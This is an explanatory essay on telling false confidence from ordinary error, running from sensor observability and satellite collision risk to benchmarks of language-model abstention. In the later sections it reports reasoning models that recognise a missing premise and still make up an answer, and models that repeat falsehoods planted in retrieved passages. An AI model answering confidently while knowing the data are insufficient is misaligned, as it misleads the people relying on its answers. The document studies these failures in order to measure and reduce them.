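An AI system with accurate confidence figures will still be wrong sometimes. *Ordinary errors* are wrong estimates that are made on sufficient data and occur no more often than the stated confidence allows. *False confidence* is confidence, stated or implied, that neither the data nor the system's record of accuracy supports. A confidence threshold allows for ordinary errors, but it does not protect against false confidence, because the confidence figures it relies on are wrong.

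An evaluator cannot tell false confidence from ordinary error by looking at a single wrong estimate, so they have to examine how the system arrived at it. It helps to check whether the data could distinguish the candidate states, whether the error rate matches the stated confidence, and whether the method tends to give strong support to false claims.

### Can the data tell the candidate states apart?

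Suppose a plant has two water tanks and one sensor, which measures only their combined volume and reads 100 litres. The tanks could hold 50 litres each, or 90 and 10, and every split that adds up to 100 fits the data equally well. If a monitor reports 50 litres in each tank, it is assuming the split, because the sensor measures only the total.

The monitor's uncertainty figures may hide this. Suppose it starts by assuming that each tank holds about 50 litres, with a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 20 litres, and then takes thousands of readings. Its uncertainty about the total falls almost to zero, but its uncertainty about each tank stops falling at about 14 litres, because the readings contain no information about the difference between the tanks. If the monitor starts with a standard deviation of 2 litres instead, the same readings lead it to report each tank to within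 about 1.4 litres. An evaluator can therefore change the starting assumptions, keep the data, and see whether the answer or its uncertainty changes much.

Control engineers call a system *observable* if no two different starting states would produce the same measurements over time. For a simple linear system, let *x* be the list of *n* quantities that make up the state, *Ax* the state one step later, and *Cx* the measurement. The system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*<sup>*n*−1</sup> has rank *n*, which means that *n* of its rows are linearly independent.

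For the two tanks, *C* is (1, 1). If nothing flows in or out, every later row is also (1, 1), so the rank is 1 and the split is unobservable. If the first tank instead loses 10% of its water every hour and the second loses none, the next row is (0.9, 1), the rank is 2, and the readings determine the split. For example, if the total falls from 100 to 94 litres in an hour, the first tank must have held 60 litres. If both tanks lose 10% an hour, the total falls to 90 litres whatever the split, so the second reading doesn't help determine it.

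Observability assumes perfect readings and a correct model. With a sensor error of half a litre, the fall in the total is uncertain by about 0.7 litres, so the estimate for the first tank is uncertain by about 7 litres. The data may then be good enough to distinguish 90 litres from 10 but not 55 from 45. If the leak is really 12% an hour, the monitor's estimate will also have an error that more readings won't correct.

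The unobservable split between the two tanks matters if one of them feeds the boiler, but not if the operator only needs to know whether the plant has enough water for the night. The software logs that become identical when one field is blanked out fail the test in the same way as the tanks.

An estimate of an unobservable state is not always falsely confident. A monitor that reports a total of 100 litres across the tanks, and reports the split as unknown, claims only what the data support. If past inspections show that the tanks are nearly always level, that record supports an even split, although the current reading does not. A monitor needs such a record to justify reporting an even split with 95% confidence.

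### Does the error rate match the stated confidence?

Of 100 estimates given with 95% confidence, about 5 should be wrong, though the exact number will vary. If the confidence is accurate and the errors are independent, 8 or more will be wrong about one time in eight, and 10 or more about 3% of the time. The chance of 20 or more is about one in ten million, so 20 wrong estimates are not ordinary error. With only 10 estimates, an error rate of 20% or more happens about 9% of the time even when the confidence is accurate.

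Monitoring errors are often not independent. If one stuck sensor causes 20 wrong estimates in an hour, they are closer to one error than to 20. A system can also be calibrated overall but falsely confident whenever a sensor fails. Suppose it gives 1,000 estimates at 95% confidence and 50 are wrong, as expected, but 40 of those errors fall among the 100 cases in which a sensor had failed. The error rate is 40% in those cases and about 1% in the rest.

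Many monitors report a number with an uncertainty rather than a claim that is right or wrong. If an evaluator knows the true values, for example from a test with better instruments, the usual check is the *normalised estimation error squared* (NEES):

NEES = *e*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*e*,

where *e* is the list of errors and *P* is the covariance matrix that the system reports, which gives the uncertainty in each quantity and how the errors vary together. For a single quantity, this is just the square of the error divided by the reported standard deviation. If the reported uncertainty is right, NEES averages out at the number of quantities estimated.

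For example, a vehicle reports its position with a standard deviation of 2 metres in each of two directions. The reported position is off by 3 metres to the east and 1 metre to the north, so NEES is 9/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, close to the expected 2. The average over 50 independent trials should fall between about 1.5 and 2.6 in 95% of such tests. An average of 8 would mean that the errors are typically twice as large as the vehicle reports. An average of 0.5 would mean that they are typically half as large as it reports, and a system that abstains when its uncertainty is high would abstain too often.

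Operators rarely know the true state while a system is running, so *innovation tests* check the monitor's predictions against measurements. The *innovation*, *ν*, is the actual reading minus the predicted one. The *normalised innovation squared* is *ν*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*ν*, where *V* combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. Its average should equal the number of measurements taken at each step. Suppose the monitor predicts a total of 100 litres with a standard deviation of 1.5 litres, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2 litres. The combined standard deviation is 2.5 litres, so a reading of 107.5 litres is three standard deviations from the prediction and scores 9, when the expected average is 1. If the uncertainties are right, a score at least that high occurs about once in 370 readings, so a single one may be chance, but several in a row would be very unlikely.

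The innovation test cannot detect errors in unobservable states. If the tanks hold 90 and 10 litres and the monitor estimates 50 in each, it still predicts the total correctly. Every innovation is small, so the monitor passes the test even though both of its estimates are off by 40 litres.

A system may fail these tests because it misused its evidence or because its model was wrong. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss both causes in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*. A system misuses evidence when it treats related errors as independent. Averaging two sensors that each have an error of 2 gives an error of 1.4 if they fail independently, but still 2 if both errors come from the same power supply. A model can be wrong about the amount of noise, which makes the reported uncertainty too small or too large, or about how the system works, which can push every estimate in the same direction.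 Yan and colleagues separate these two model errors because they need different corrections.

### Can the method strongly support a false claim?

A method can be well calibrated and still fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose a method gives a collision probability of 0.00005 for each of 100,000 encounters between satellites, and 5 of them end in collisions. The predicted probability matches the collision rate, but the method reported 99.995% confidence in safety before each collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the standard way of calculating collision risk has this defect. They use "false confidence" in a narrower, technical sense, for a method that is nearly certain to give high belief to some particular false claim.

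#### Probability dilution

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, tracking data give an estimate of how far apart they will be, with some uncertainty. The standard method places a bell-shaped probability distribution around the estimated position of one object relative to the other. It then adds up the probability inside a circle whose radius, *R*, is the two objects' combined radius. If the uncertainty is the same in both directions, with standard deviation *S*, and *S* is much larger than *R*, the computed probability of collision is about

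(*R*² / 2*S*²) × exp(−*D*² / 2*S*²),

where *D* is the estimated miss distance.

Worse data increase *S*, which has two opposite effects. The exponential factor rises, because a large tracking error could explain the apparent gap between the objects. The fraction in front of it falls, because the same circle covers a smaller part of a wider distribution. Once *S* exceeds about 0.7*D*, the second effect is stronger and the computed risk falls, which engineers call *probability dilution*. For a combined radius of 5 metres and an estimated miss distance of 25 metres, the exact calculation gives a collision probability of 0.2% when the uncertainty is 8 metres, 1.5% at 17.5 metres, 0.12% at 100 metres and 0.002% at 800 metres.

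The calculation would make sense if the uncertainty came from real movement. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide unless one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. A harder push makes a miss more likely. Worse tracking data don't change either satellite's path, and so don't make a miss more likely.

For any given uncertainty, the computed probability is highest when the data point to a direct hit (*D* = 0), where it equals 1 − exp(−*R*²/2*S*²). The table compares this maximum with 0.00044, the level at which, according to Balch and colleagues, NASA's collision-risk team treated an encounter as high-risk.

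| Uncertainty ÷ combined radius | Highest possible collision probability | Chance that a true direct hit reaches 0.00044 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.00125 | 65% |
| 34 | 0.00043 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0 |

When the uncertainty is 100 times the satellites' combined radius, the method gives at least 99.995% confidence that they will miss, even if they are about to collide. Above a ratio of about 34, the calculated risk can never reach the high-risk level. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is an uncertainty of about 170 metres. Balch and colleagues note that uncertainties of hundreds of metres are usual, and that they can grow to kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

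The last column follows from the formula above. If the satellites are on course for a direct hit, the exponential factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the chance of exceeding a level *T* is about 1 − 2*TS*²/*R*², or zero if that is negative. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, uses a general version of this formula for unequal uncertainties. Lowering *T* helps but does not remove the problem. A level of 0.0001, which NASA has since used, moves the limit from a ratio of 34 to about 71.

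#### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond satellites to any method that expresses its uncertainty about a continuous quantity as an ordinary probability distribution with a finite peak. Whatever the quantity's true value, there is a false claim to which the method will assign at least 99% belief at least 99% of the time. The same holds for any other level of belief and any other frequency short of 100%.

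The proof starts with a very small interval around the true value. The distribution can put only a little probability in that interval, so it gives nearly all of its probability to the false claim that the value lies outside. For example, suppose the true level in a tank is 50 cm and the monitor places a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm around each reading. Whatever the reading, the curve puts at most 0.8% of its probability within 0.01 cm of 50 cm, so at least 99.2% goes to the false claim that the level is more than 0.01 cm from 50 cm.

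A plant operator would not ask about that claim. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, accepts that some of the affected claims are trivial, but gives examples that are not. In one, he simulated sets of ten readings from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the true ratio of standard deviation to mean was 10. A standard Bayesian method, with starting assumptions designed for estimating this ratio, usually assigned a probability close to 1 to the false claim that the ratio was at most 9.

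It is harder to determine which useful claims false confidence affects. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases involve non-linear functions that combine several unknowns. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, proved a partial answer for normally distributed errors. Roughly, false confidence arises for claims that the state lies outside a convex region (one with no dents or holes) when the true state is on the region's edge. "No collision" is such a claim, because it places the relative position outside a circle. If the true distance is 1 and the uncertainty in each direction is also 1, the method always assigns more than 60% probability to the false claim that the distance is greater than 1. Martin suspects that all non-linear claims are affected at least mildly,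 but has not proved it.

Linear claims are safe from false confidence in this setting. For example, a monitor can use an ordinary bell curve to check whether one directly measured temperature is above 80 degrees. A monitor that combines two vibration readings into an overall strength needs more care, because noise in either direction tends to make the vibration look stronger than it is.

#### The Martin–Liu validity criterion

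Ordinary probabilities have to add up to 1. If poor data leave a method with little belief in a collision, it must put the rest into "no collision", even though the data don't support that either. Balch and colleagues therefore turn to belief functions, which can give low belief to both. They require the method to meet the *Martin–Liu validity criterion*: for every false claim *A* and every α between 0 and 1,

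Pr(belief in *A* ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

When a claim is false, a valid method may give it 99% belief at most 1% of the time. The method must let beliefs add up to less than 1, but this is not enough, because beliefs that add up to just under 1 could be almost as misleading as beliefs that add up to exactly 1.

Confidence regions meet the criterion. A 99% confidence region is a set of possible states, calculated so that 99% of such regions contain the true one. The method gives 99% belief to any claim that is true throughout the region and none to any other claim. If the region includes both collisions and misses, neither gets any belief, which in abstention terms means the data are insufficient.

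In orbit, the regions are ellipsoids around the two estimated positions. Balch and colleagues propose moving a satellite whenever the ellipsoids come closer together than the two objects' combined radius. If the ellipsoids extend four standard deviations in each direction, at most 0.227% of encounters would end in collision, even if every encounter began on a collision course. This limit assumes that tracking errors are unbiased and normally distributed. Ellipsoids this close mean only that a collision remains plausible, so an operator with time can collect more data before deciding whether to move.

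#### Replies from statisticians

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the standard calculation is misleading but think the remedy can be simpler. They use a *confidence distribution*, which looks like an ordinary probability distribution but gives intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate. The important difference is that they construct it directly for the distance between the satellites, instead of deriving it from a distribution for the position. Their confidence in a collision is the chance that satellites exactly one combined radius apart would produce an estimated distance at least as large as the one observed.

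One test used satellites that would just touch, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00. As the noise increased, the Bayesian probability of a miss kept rising. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of the simulated data sets. In one example, with an estimated distance of 5.00 and an uncertainty of 2.50, the Bayesian probability of a collision was just under 5%, while the confidence distribution gave 22%.

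Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that this can work for collisions, because the operator needs only a one-sided answer about whether the distance is below a limit. They object to the general claim that confidence distributions are free of false confidence. When the true distance was 2, the same distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. Monitors often have to judge this kind of claim, such as whether a pressure is outside its normal range.

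Their own solution converts the same curve into a plausibility for each possible value. The support for a claim is then 1 minus the highest plausibility of any value that would make the claim false. If a distance of 2 is still plausible, the claim that the distance is outside the range from 1.5 to 2.5 gets little support. So the disagreement is mostly about whether one distribution can safely be used to answer every question. An operator who asks only one-sided questions, and derives a new distribution for each quantity, can use either method.

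The Bayesian reply concerns the starting assumptions, or *prior*. Martin's 2019 paper accepts that false confidence is not a concern when the prior represents real information about how often different states occur, although the result is then only as good as that information. The standard collision calculation has no such prior. Morris and colleagues show that it implicitly treats every relative position on an infinite plane as equally likely, which makes a collision practically impossible before any data arrive. They also tried to estimate a better prior from Hubble Space Telescope records, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation.

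In his Bayesian response, *Review of Martin, Ryan (2019) False confidence, non-additive beliefs*, Evans argues that evidence should be measured by how much the data change a belief, not by how strong the belief is afterwards. Suppose encounters really are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 1 km, and the two objects have a combined radius of 5 metres. Before any tracking, the chance of a collision is 25 in a million. If data with an uncertainty of 100 metres then point to a direct hit, the chance rises to about 1,250 in a million. A miss is still 99.9% likely, but the risk is 50 times higher than before, so on Evans' principle the data are evidence for a collision. He also recommends calculating in advance how often the planned data would give evidence against a true value, and collecting more data if that would happen too often.

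If that prior is right, 99.9% of encounters with such data will be misses. The Bayesian figure is the share of encounters with similar data that will end in a collision, which depends on how rare collisions are, just as precision depends on how rare correct abstentions are. Balch and colleagues want to know what share of true collisions the method will detect, which, like recall, does not depend on how rare they are. An operator needs both figures, and a flat prior chosen for convenience does not reliably provide either.

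#### The cost of avoiding false confidence

The people who run NASA's collision assessments knew about dilution and continued to use the standard probability. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare dilution to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has evidence that they are far apart. Their decision table therefore lists a low probability from poor data as "No Conclusion" instead of "Safe".

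They still recommend that operators treat it like any other low probability and not move the satellite. Manoeuvres carry their own risks and interrupt the satellite's work, and about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track. In their sample of about 11,000 encounters, a rule based on overlapping regions would have required 6 to 10 times as many actions as the standard threshold. This is a reasonable argument about how to act even though the data remain insufficient.

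Later figures suggest that dilution changes few decisions but could hide many true collisions. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) examined NASA records from 2018 to 2023. One day before closest approach, satellites at 600 to 800 km each had about 1.1 encounters per year in which better data could have pushed the collision probability over the threshold, and about as many in which it was already over. Requiring no overlap at three standard deviations would have flagged 78 encounters. Morris and colleagues calculate that the standard threshold would detect an average of only 39% to 71% of direct hits for three missions. A test that starts by presuming a collision could detect 99.99%, but early estimates suggest that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

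### Classifying one wrong estimate

After a failure, an investigator usually has one wrong estimate and wants to know what kind it was. The three tests can be combined into a procedure:

1. Write down what the system claimed, how confident it was, and what data it had at the time. Leave out anything that people learned later.
2. Look for another state that fits those data and would have called for a different action. If there is one, the estimate was unsupported. It was also falsely confident unless past frequencies justified the confidence.
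3. If the data were sufficient, collect earlier estimates made with similar confidence in similar conditions, choosing them without regard to whether they were right. Check whether the number of errors is higher than the confidence allows. If nobody knows the true states, use an innovation test.
4. Simulate the method many times with the true state that the investigation found and fresh measurement errors. If it gives the wrong claim at least 95% confidence in clearly more than 5% of the runs, it is prone to false confidence in states like this one.
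5. If the data were sufficient and neither the record nor the simulation shows a problem, classify the estimate as an ordinary error. If the record is too short and a realistic simulation is impossible, leave it unclassified.

The claim in step 4 has to be the one the operator relied on, because by the false confidence theorem, an investigator who already knows the true value can always invent a claim on which the method would fail.

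Suppose a monitor reports with 95% confidence that a valve is closed, but the valve is open. If the valve's position sensor had failed and the monitor relied on a flow reading of zero, that reading was also consistent with an open valve and a stopped pump. The reading alone did not support the estimate, so the monitor would need a good record in such cases to justify its 95% confidence. If the position sensor was working and 18 of 400 earlier estimates at this confidence were wrong, the 4.5% error rate suggests an ordinary error, provided that the simulation shows nothing unusual. With only 12 earlier estimates, the record would be too short to show whether the error was ordinary.

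A single error is weak evidence about an error rate. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is wrong 20% of the time instead of the promised 5%. One error alone raises that chance to about 31%. If the system's other 19 estimates were right, the chance falls to below 2%, because 19 right estimates are much more likely from the better system. Investigators usually start with the error and may never count the right estimates.

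Yan and colleagues make a similar point about navigation systems. The probability that a system will have a dangerous error and give no timely warning is called its integrity risk. When this happens, the cause may be a fault that the designers overlooked, or the event may be one of the rare failures already included in that risk. It calls for an investigation but does not prove that the risk is higher than claimed. Very high stated confidence is easier to refute. If a system were right 99.9999% of the time, as claimed, the chance of an error in its first 100 estimates would be about one in 10,000.

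An investigator can show that the data were insufficient to determine the system's state by finding a second state that would have produced the same readings. One case is enough, because the result depends on which states the readings could distinguish, not on how often the monitor is wrong. The investigator needs the original readings, so the check is impossible if the monitor stores only its estimates.

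## Controlled tests with questions that cannot be answered

Researchers can test language models by writing questions that have no supportable answer and mixing them with ordinary ones. They then know in advance whether the data are sufficient for each question, whereas someone investigating a single failure has to work that out afterwards.

### Making a question unanswerable

One method is to remove a necessary fact from a question with a known answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem leaves out the rate for the first 16 minutes, so the call costs $4 plus an unknown amount.

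Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, took problems from three well-known maths and science tests and deleted everything before the final question. A question cut down this far may be easier to recognise as incomplete than one that lacks a single figure. The QuestBench tests include school maths problems with one variable removed, which are closer to a plant where one sensor has failed and the rest still work.

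Other questions rest on a false premise, such as "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won two, so a model should point out the mistake instead of giving a year.

Some questions about unknown facts have no agreed answer, and no extra detail would provide one. Others have an answer that the model may not know, such as an obscure person's birthplace. Whether a model should abstain on this second kind depends on what the model knows, so researchers have to judge its abstentions by outcome. Kirichenko and colleagues also include questions whose answers changed after the models' training data ended.

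The last method is to supply a misleading passage. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Yohanes Setiawan took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a false one of the same type. For example, he changed the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. He checked that the true answer no longer appeared, then mixed the edited passage with four others that did not answer the question.

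All these methods produce some faulty questions. Setiawan could make a clean replacement for only 532 of 1,000 questions, and when he checked 200 of the edited passages, 26 no longer made sense. Removing details can also leave a question that people would reasonably answer. For example, many people would answer "Who is the prime minister?" by naming their own country's.

### Using a second model as judge

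AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, so Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each response as an abstention or not. Responses that express doubt, point out a problem with the question or answer only part of it also count as abstentions, which leaves many borderline cases. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A response that gives the dose for a 10 kg dog and adds that the owner should check the weight could reasonably count either way.

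The judge agreed with human markers on 88% of sampled responses. If it misclassifies 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a model that never abstains will appear to abstain on 12% of questions, and one that abstains on 90% will appear to abstain on about 80%. A real gap of 20 percentage points between two models will appear to be about 15.

Errors that vary from model to model are more serious, because they can change the ranking. The human markers checked responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is trained to write out its working before answering, as reasoning models are. This working is especially hard to judge. When Kirichenko and colleagues included it, the judge found more abstentions, but a smaller share of them were appropriate. The effect was strongest for models such as s1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and check its steps. The main results therefore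 use only the final answers.

Like Zhu and Pu, Setiawan used a fixed format, which removed the need for a judge. The format had a field that could contain only "answer" or "abstain", so the results don't show how often a model would hedge if it could write freely.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstention was sometimes the right response. They added three tests they had altered themselves, for a total of 20 datasets covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. The main measure is recall, because the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

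The 20 tested models had nearly perfect recall on one set of questions with no known answer and almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall. Size made almost no difference within the Llama family, even between the versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average. They did worse even on maths and science, the focus of their training. Letting s1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its recall stayed the same or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

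The likely cause is that this training rewards right answers to problems that always have one. Published versions of the model Tulu 3 from each stage of its training give some support for this. The early stages improved abstention in most categories, and the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced it. For missing context, the category most like a failed sensor, recall instead fell sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the training examples contained few such questions.

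Reasoning models often detect that a question cannot be answered but answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. Li and Gu found that when the reasoning of Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise, the model still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Developers might therefore be able to improve abstention without teaching a model to recognise missing information. On AbstentionBench, a prompt listing the situations that call for abstention raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models.

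Newer tests show the same weakness. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, every model was worse at abstaining on the unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. Ordinary versions of the same models tended to be better at abstaining than at answering. The study used a different, larger judge, so errors by the original judge are unlikely to explain the effect of reasoning training.

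They also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the responses of 83 participants. People recognised unanswerable questions better than any of the reasoning models. However, the people had an easier task, because they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free-form answers that a judge marked.

These models have at most 32 billion parameters. The finding that size barely matters comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and it may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

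### SimpleQA with stated penalties

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four larger, frontier models and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but some of their scores at the higher penalties were negative.

A negative score means the model gave too many answers that were not worth the risk, because even a model that knows nothing can score 0 by abstaining. The table shows how much GPT-5-mini and o4-mini needed to change their behaviour. It lists what the answers they gave when the prompt stated no penalty would have scored under each penalty, in points per 100 questions.

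| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 16 | −5 | −46 | −171 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 21 | −56 | −210 | −671 |

If GPT-5-mini kept all its right answers, it would have to reduce its wrong answers from 20.8% of the questions to below 5.3% to score above zero at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, it would have to reduce them to below 1.8%.

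### Current results on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, in October 2026. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Across 86 models, scores on published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the published ones.

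Claude Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores (percentage right minus percentage wrong), with 67, 65 and 64 at different settings. Other models have the lowest hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't correct), with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon and 8% for the very small LFM3-1.7B.

LFM3's rate of 8% shows that it usually abstains when it doesn't know the answer, but not that it knows much. A model with the same rate that got 50% of the questions right would get 4% wrong and abstain on the rest. If it got only 5% right, it would get 7.6% wrong, so most of its answers would be false. A model that abstained on everything would have a rate of 0%.

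The Gemini models may be a better choice than Fable when wrong answers are heavily penalised. Fable has the top three net scores, so Gemini 4 Carbon's can be at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon therefore gets at most about 65% of the questions right, compared with 79% for Fable at its best setting. But Fable also gets about 12% wrong. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Fable's present answers would score −29 per 100 questions. If Carbon got half the questions right, it would get 2% wrong and score 32. Fable might abstain more and score higher if the prompt stated the penalty.

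### Separating good judgement from caution

A model can make fewer errors by choosing well which questions to skip, or just by skipping more of them. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to know whether the model would have answered the skipped questions correctly.

#### Forcing a guess after each abstention

Zong and colleagues make the model give its best guess whenever it abstains. They calculate the share of all wrong answers that the model withheld at first ("errors caught") and the share of all right answers that it gave straight away ("right answers kept"). The sum of these shares minus 1 measures how well the model's abstentions separate wrong answers from right ones. A model that abstains at random on 40% of questions catches 40% of its errors and keeps 60% of its right answers, so it scores 0, as does a model that always abstains.

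The table compares three methods on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The simplest is a prompt that instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The confidence threshold keeps only the answers in which the model states the most confidence. I-CALM, Zong and colleagues' method, uses a prompt that requests a confidence figure, lists the points for each outcome, and includes five principles about honesty and evidence. The researchers set the threshold so that it answered as many questions as I-CALM did.

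| Model and method | Questions answered | Errors caught | Right answers kept | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29% | 88% | 47% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence threshold | 56% | 66% | 82% | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 64% | 81% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70% | 47% | 84% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence threshold | 71% | 48% | 85% | 0.328 |
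| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 50% | 88% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence threshold | 45% | 64% | 64% | 0.275 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 69% | 81% | 0.490 |

Llama replied "I don't know" almost every time when the prompt allowed it. This prevented all its wrong answers, but also nearly all its correct ones. With the same prompt, 22% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were wrong. That was the lowest share among the three methods used with this model, but it also withheld more than half of its correct answers.

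Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves aim by 28.7% on average over the confidence threshold. Most of this gain comes from Llama, which improved by 78%. GPT-5 mini got 8% worse, so a developer using it could do slightly better with the simple threshold.

The measure also shows what each part of I-CALM does. When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence, its error rate on the questions it answered improved from 36% to 26%, but it answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and its aim fell from 0.44 to 0.30.

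This method depends on the model trying to answer correctly when it has to guess. If it guessed carelessly, more of its withheld answers would be wrong, and its abstentions would seem more justified than they were. The share of wrong answers after forced guesses changed only modestly between prompts, so careless guessing probably doesn't explain the improvement.

#### Counting only questions the model can answer

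Setiawan instead used questions that come with documents. He tested three small models with 3.8 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each question appeared with all the needed passages, with some of them replaced, with none of them, or with one misleading passage. He counted unnecessary abstentions only on questions that the model answered correctly when given all the evidence and told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient.

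When the evidence was missing, models instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of the questions. When given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6%. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood, and only 3% gave the true answer.

| Method | Answers despite a misleading passage | Unnecessary abstentions with full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if evidence is insufficient | 41.6% | 0% by definition |
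| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check of each passage against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

For the comparison, the model also answers the question without any passages. If its confidence in that answer is at least 50% and the answer disagrees with the one it gave with passages, the system abstains. This catches many false passages but also withholds half of the answers that would have been correct. In the final method, a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer given without passages. This method withholds fewer correct answers but fails when that answer contains the same falsehood as the passage.

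The zero in the table does not include right answers that the instruction to abstain suppressed. Setiawan used that instruction when choosing the questions, which excluded those cases from the set. With all the evidence available, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been right.

It is also debatable whether the models should have abstained on the misleading questions. The edited passage gives a clear answer, and nothing in the other four passages contradicts it. The models could have doubted that answer only from memory, but they could answer just 12% of these questions without documents. For the rest, a careful reader would usually have had no reason to abstain. Repeating the planted answer in those cases is more like reading a faulty gauge correctly than guessing without data.

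On average, models abstained on 81.7% of the misleading questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires linking facts from two passages, and on 52.4% of those from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. Setiawan suggests that falsifying a passage in HotpotQA breaks the link between the facts and so makes the falsehood easier to notice, but he did not test this directly.

### What training for abstention costs

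Several groups trained models to abstain in 2026 and reported how many correct answers the models lost as a result. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 1 point for success, 0 for an error and *c* points for a safe fallback such as abstaining.

Ordinary training with these rewards often failed because the training signal faded, as described earlier. In a maze where the model could either reach a goal or retreat to a safe square, it learned within a few updates to retreat every time. A small language model trained on maths ended up always abstaining.

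Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − *c*) log *p*<sub>success</sub> + *c* log(1 − *p*<sub>error</sub>).

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the training signal doesn't fade when the model stops attempting the task and continues to favor further attempts.

One 4-billion-parameter model was trained to follow instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious instruction reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of the questions, compared with the boldest. Success fell by only 3.1 percentage points, but the model had solved at most 20.9% of the problems under the boldest instruction, so it lost at least one in seven of its right answers. At most two thirds of its remaining answers were right, although the cautious instruction (*c* = 0.8) was meant to make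 it answer only when it was more than 80% confident.

Some of this caution carried over to AbstentionBench. The trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.677 with the most cautious instruction and 0.472 with a bolder one. An ordinary model of the same size and family scored 0.590.

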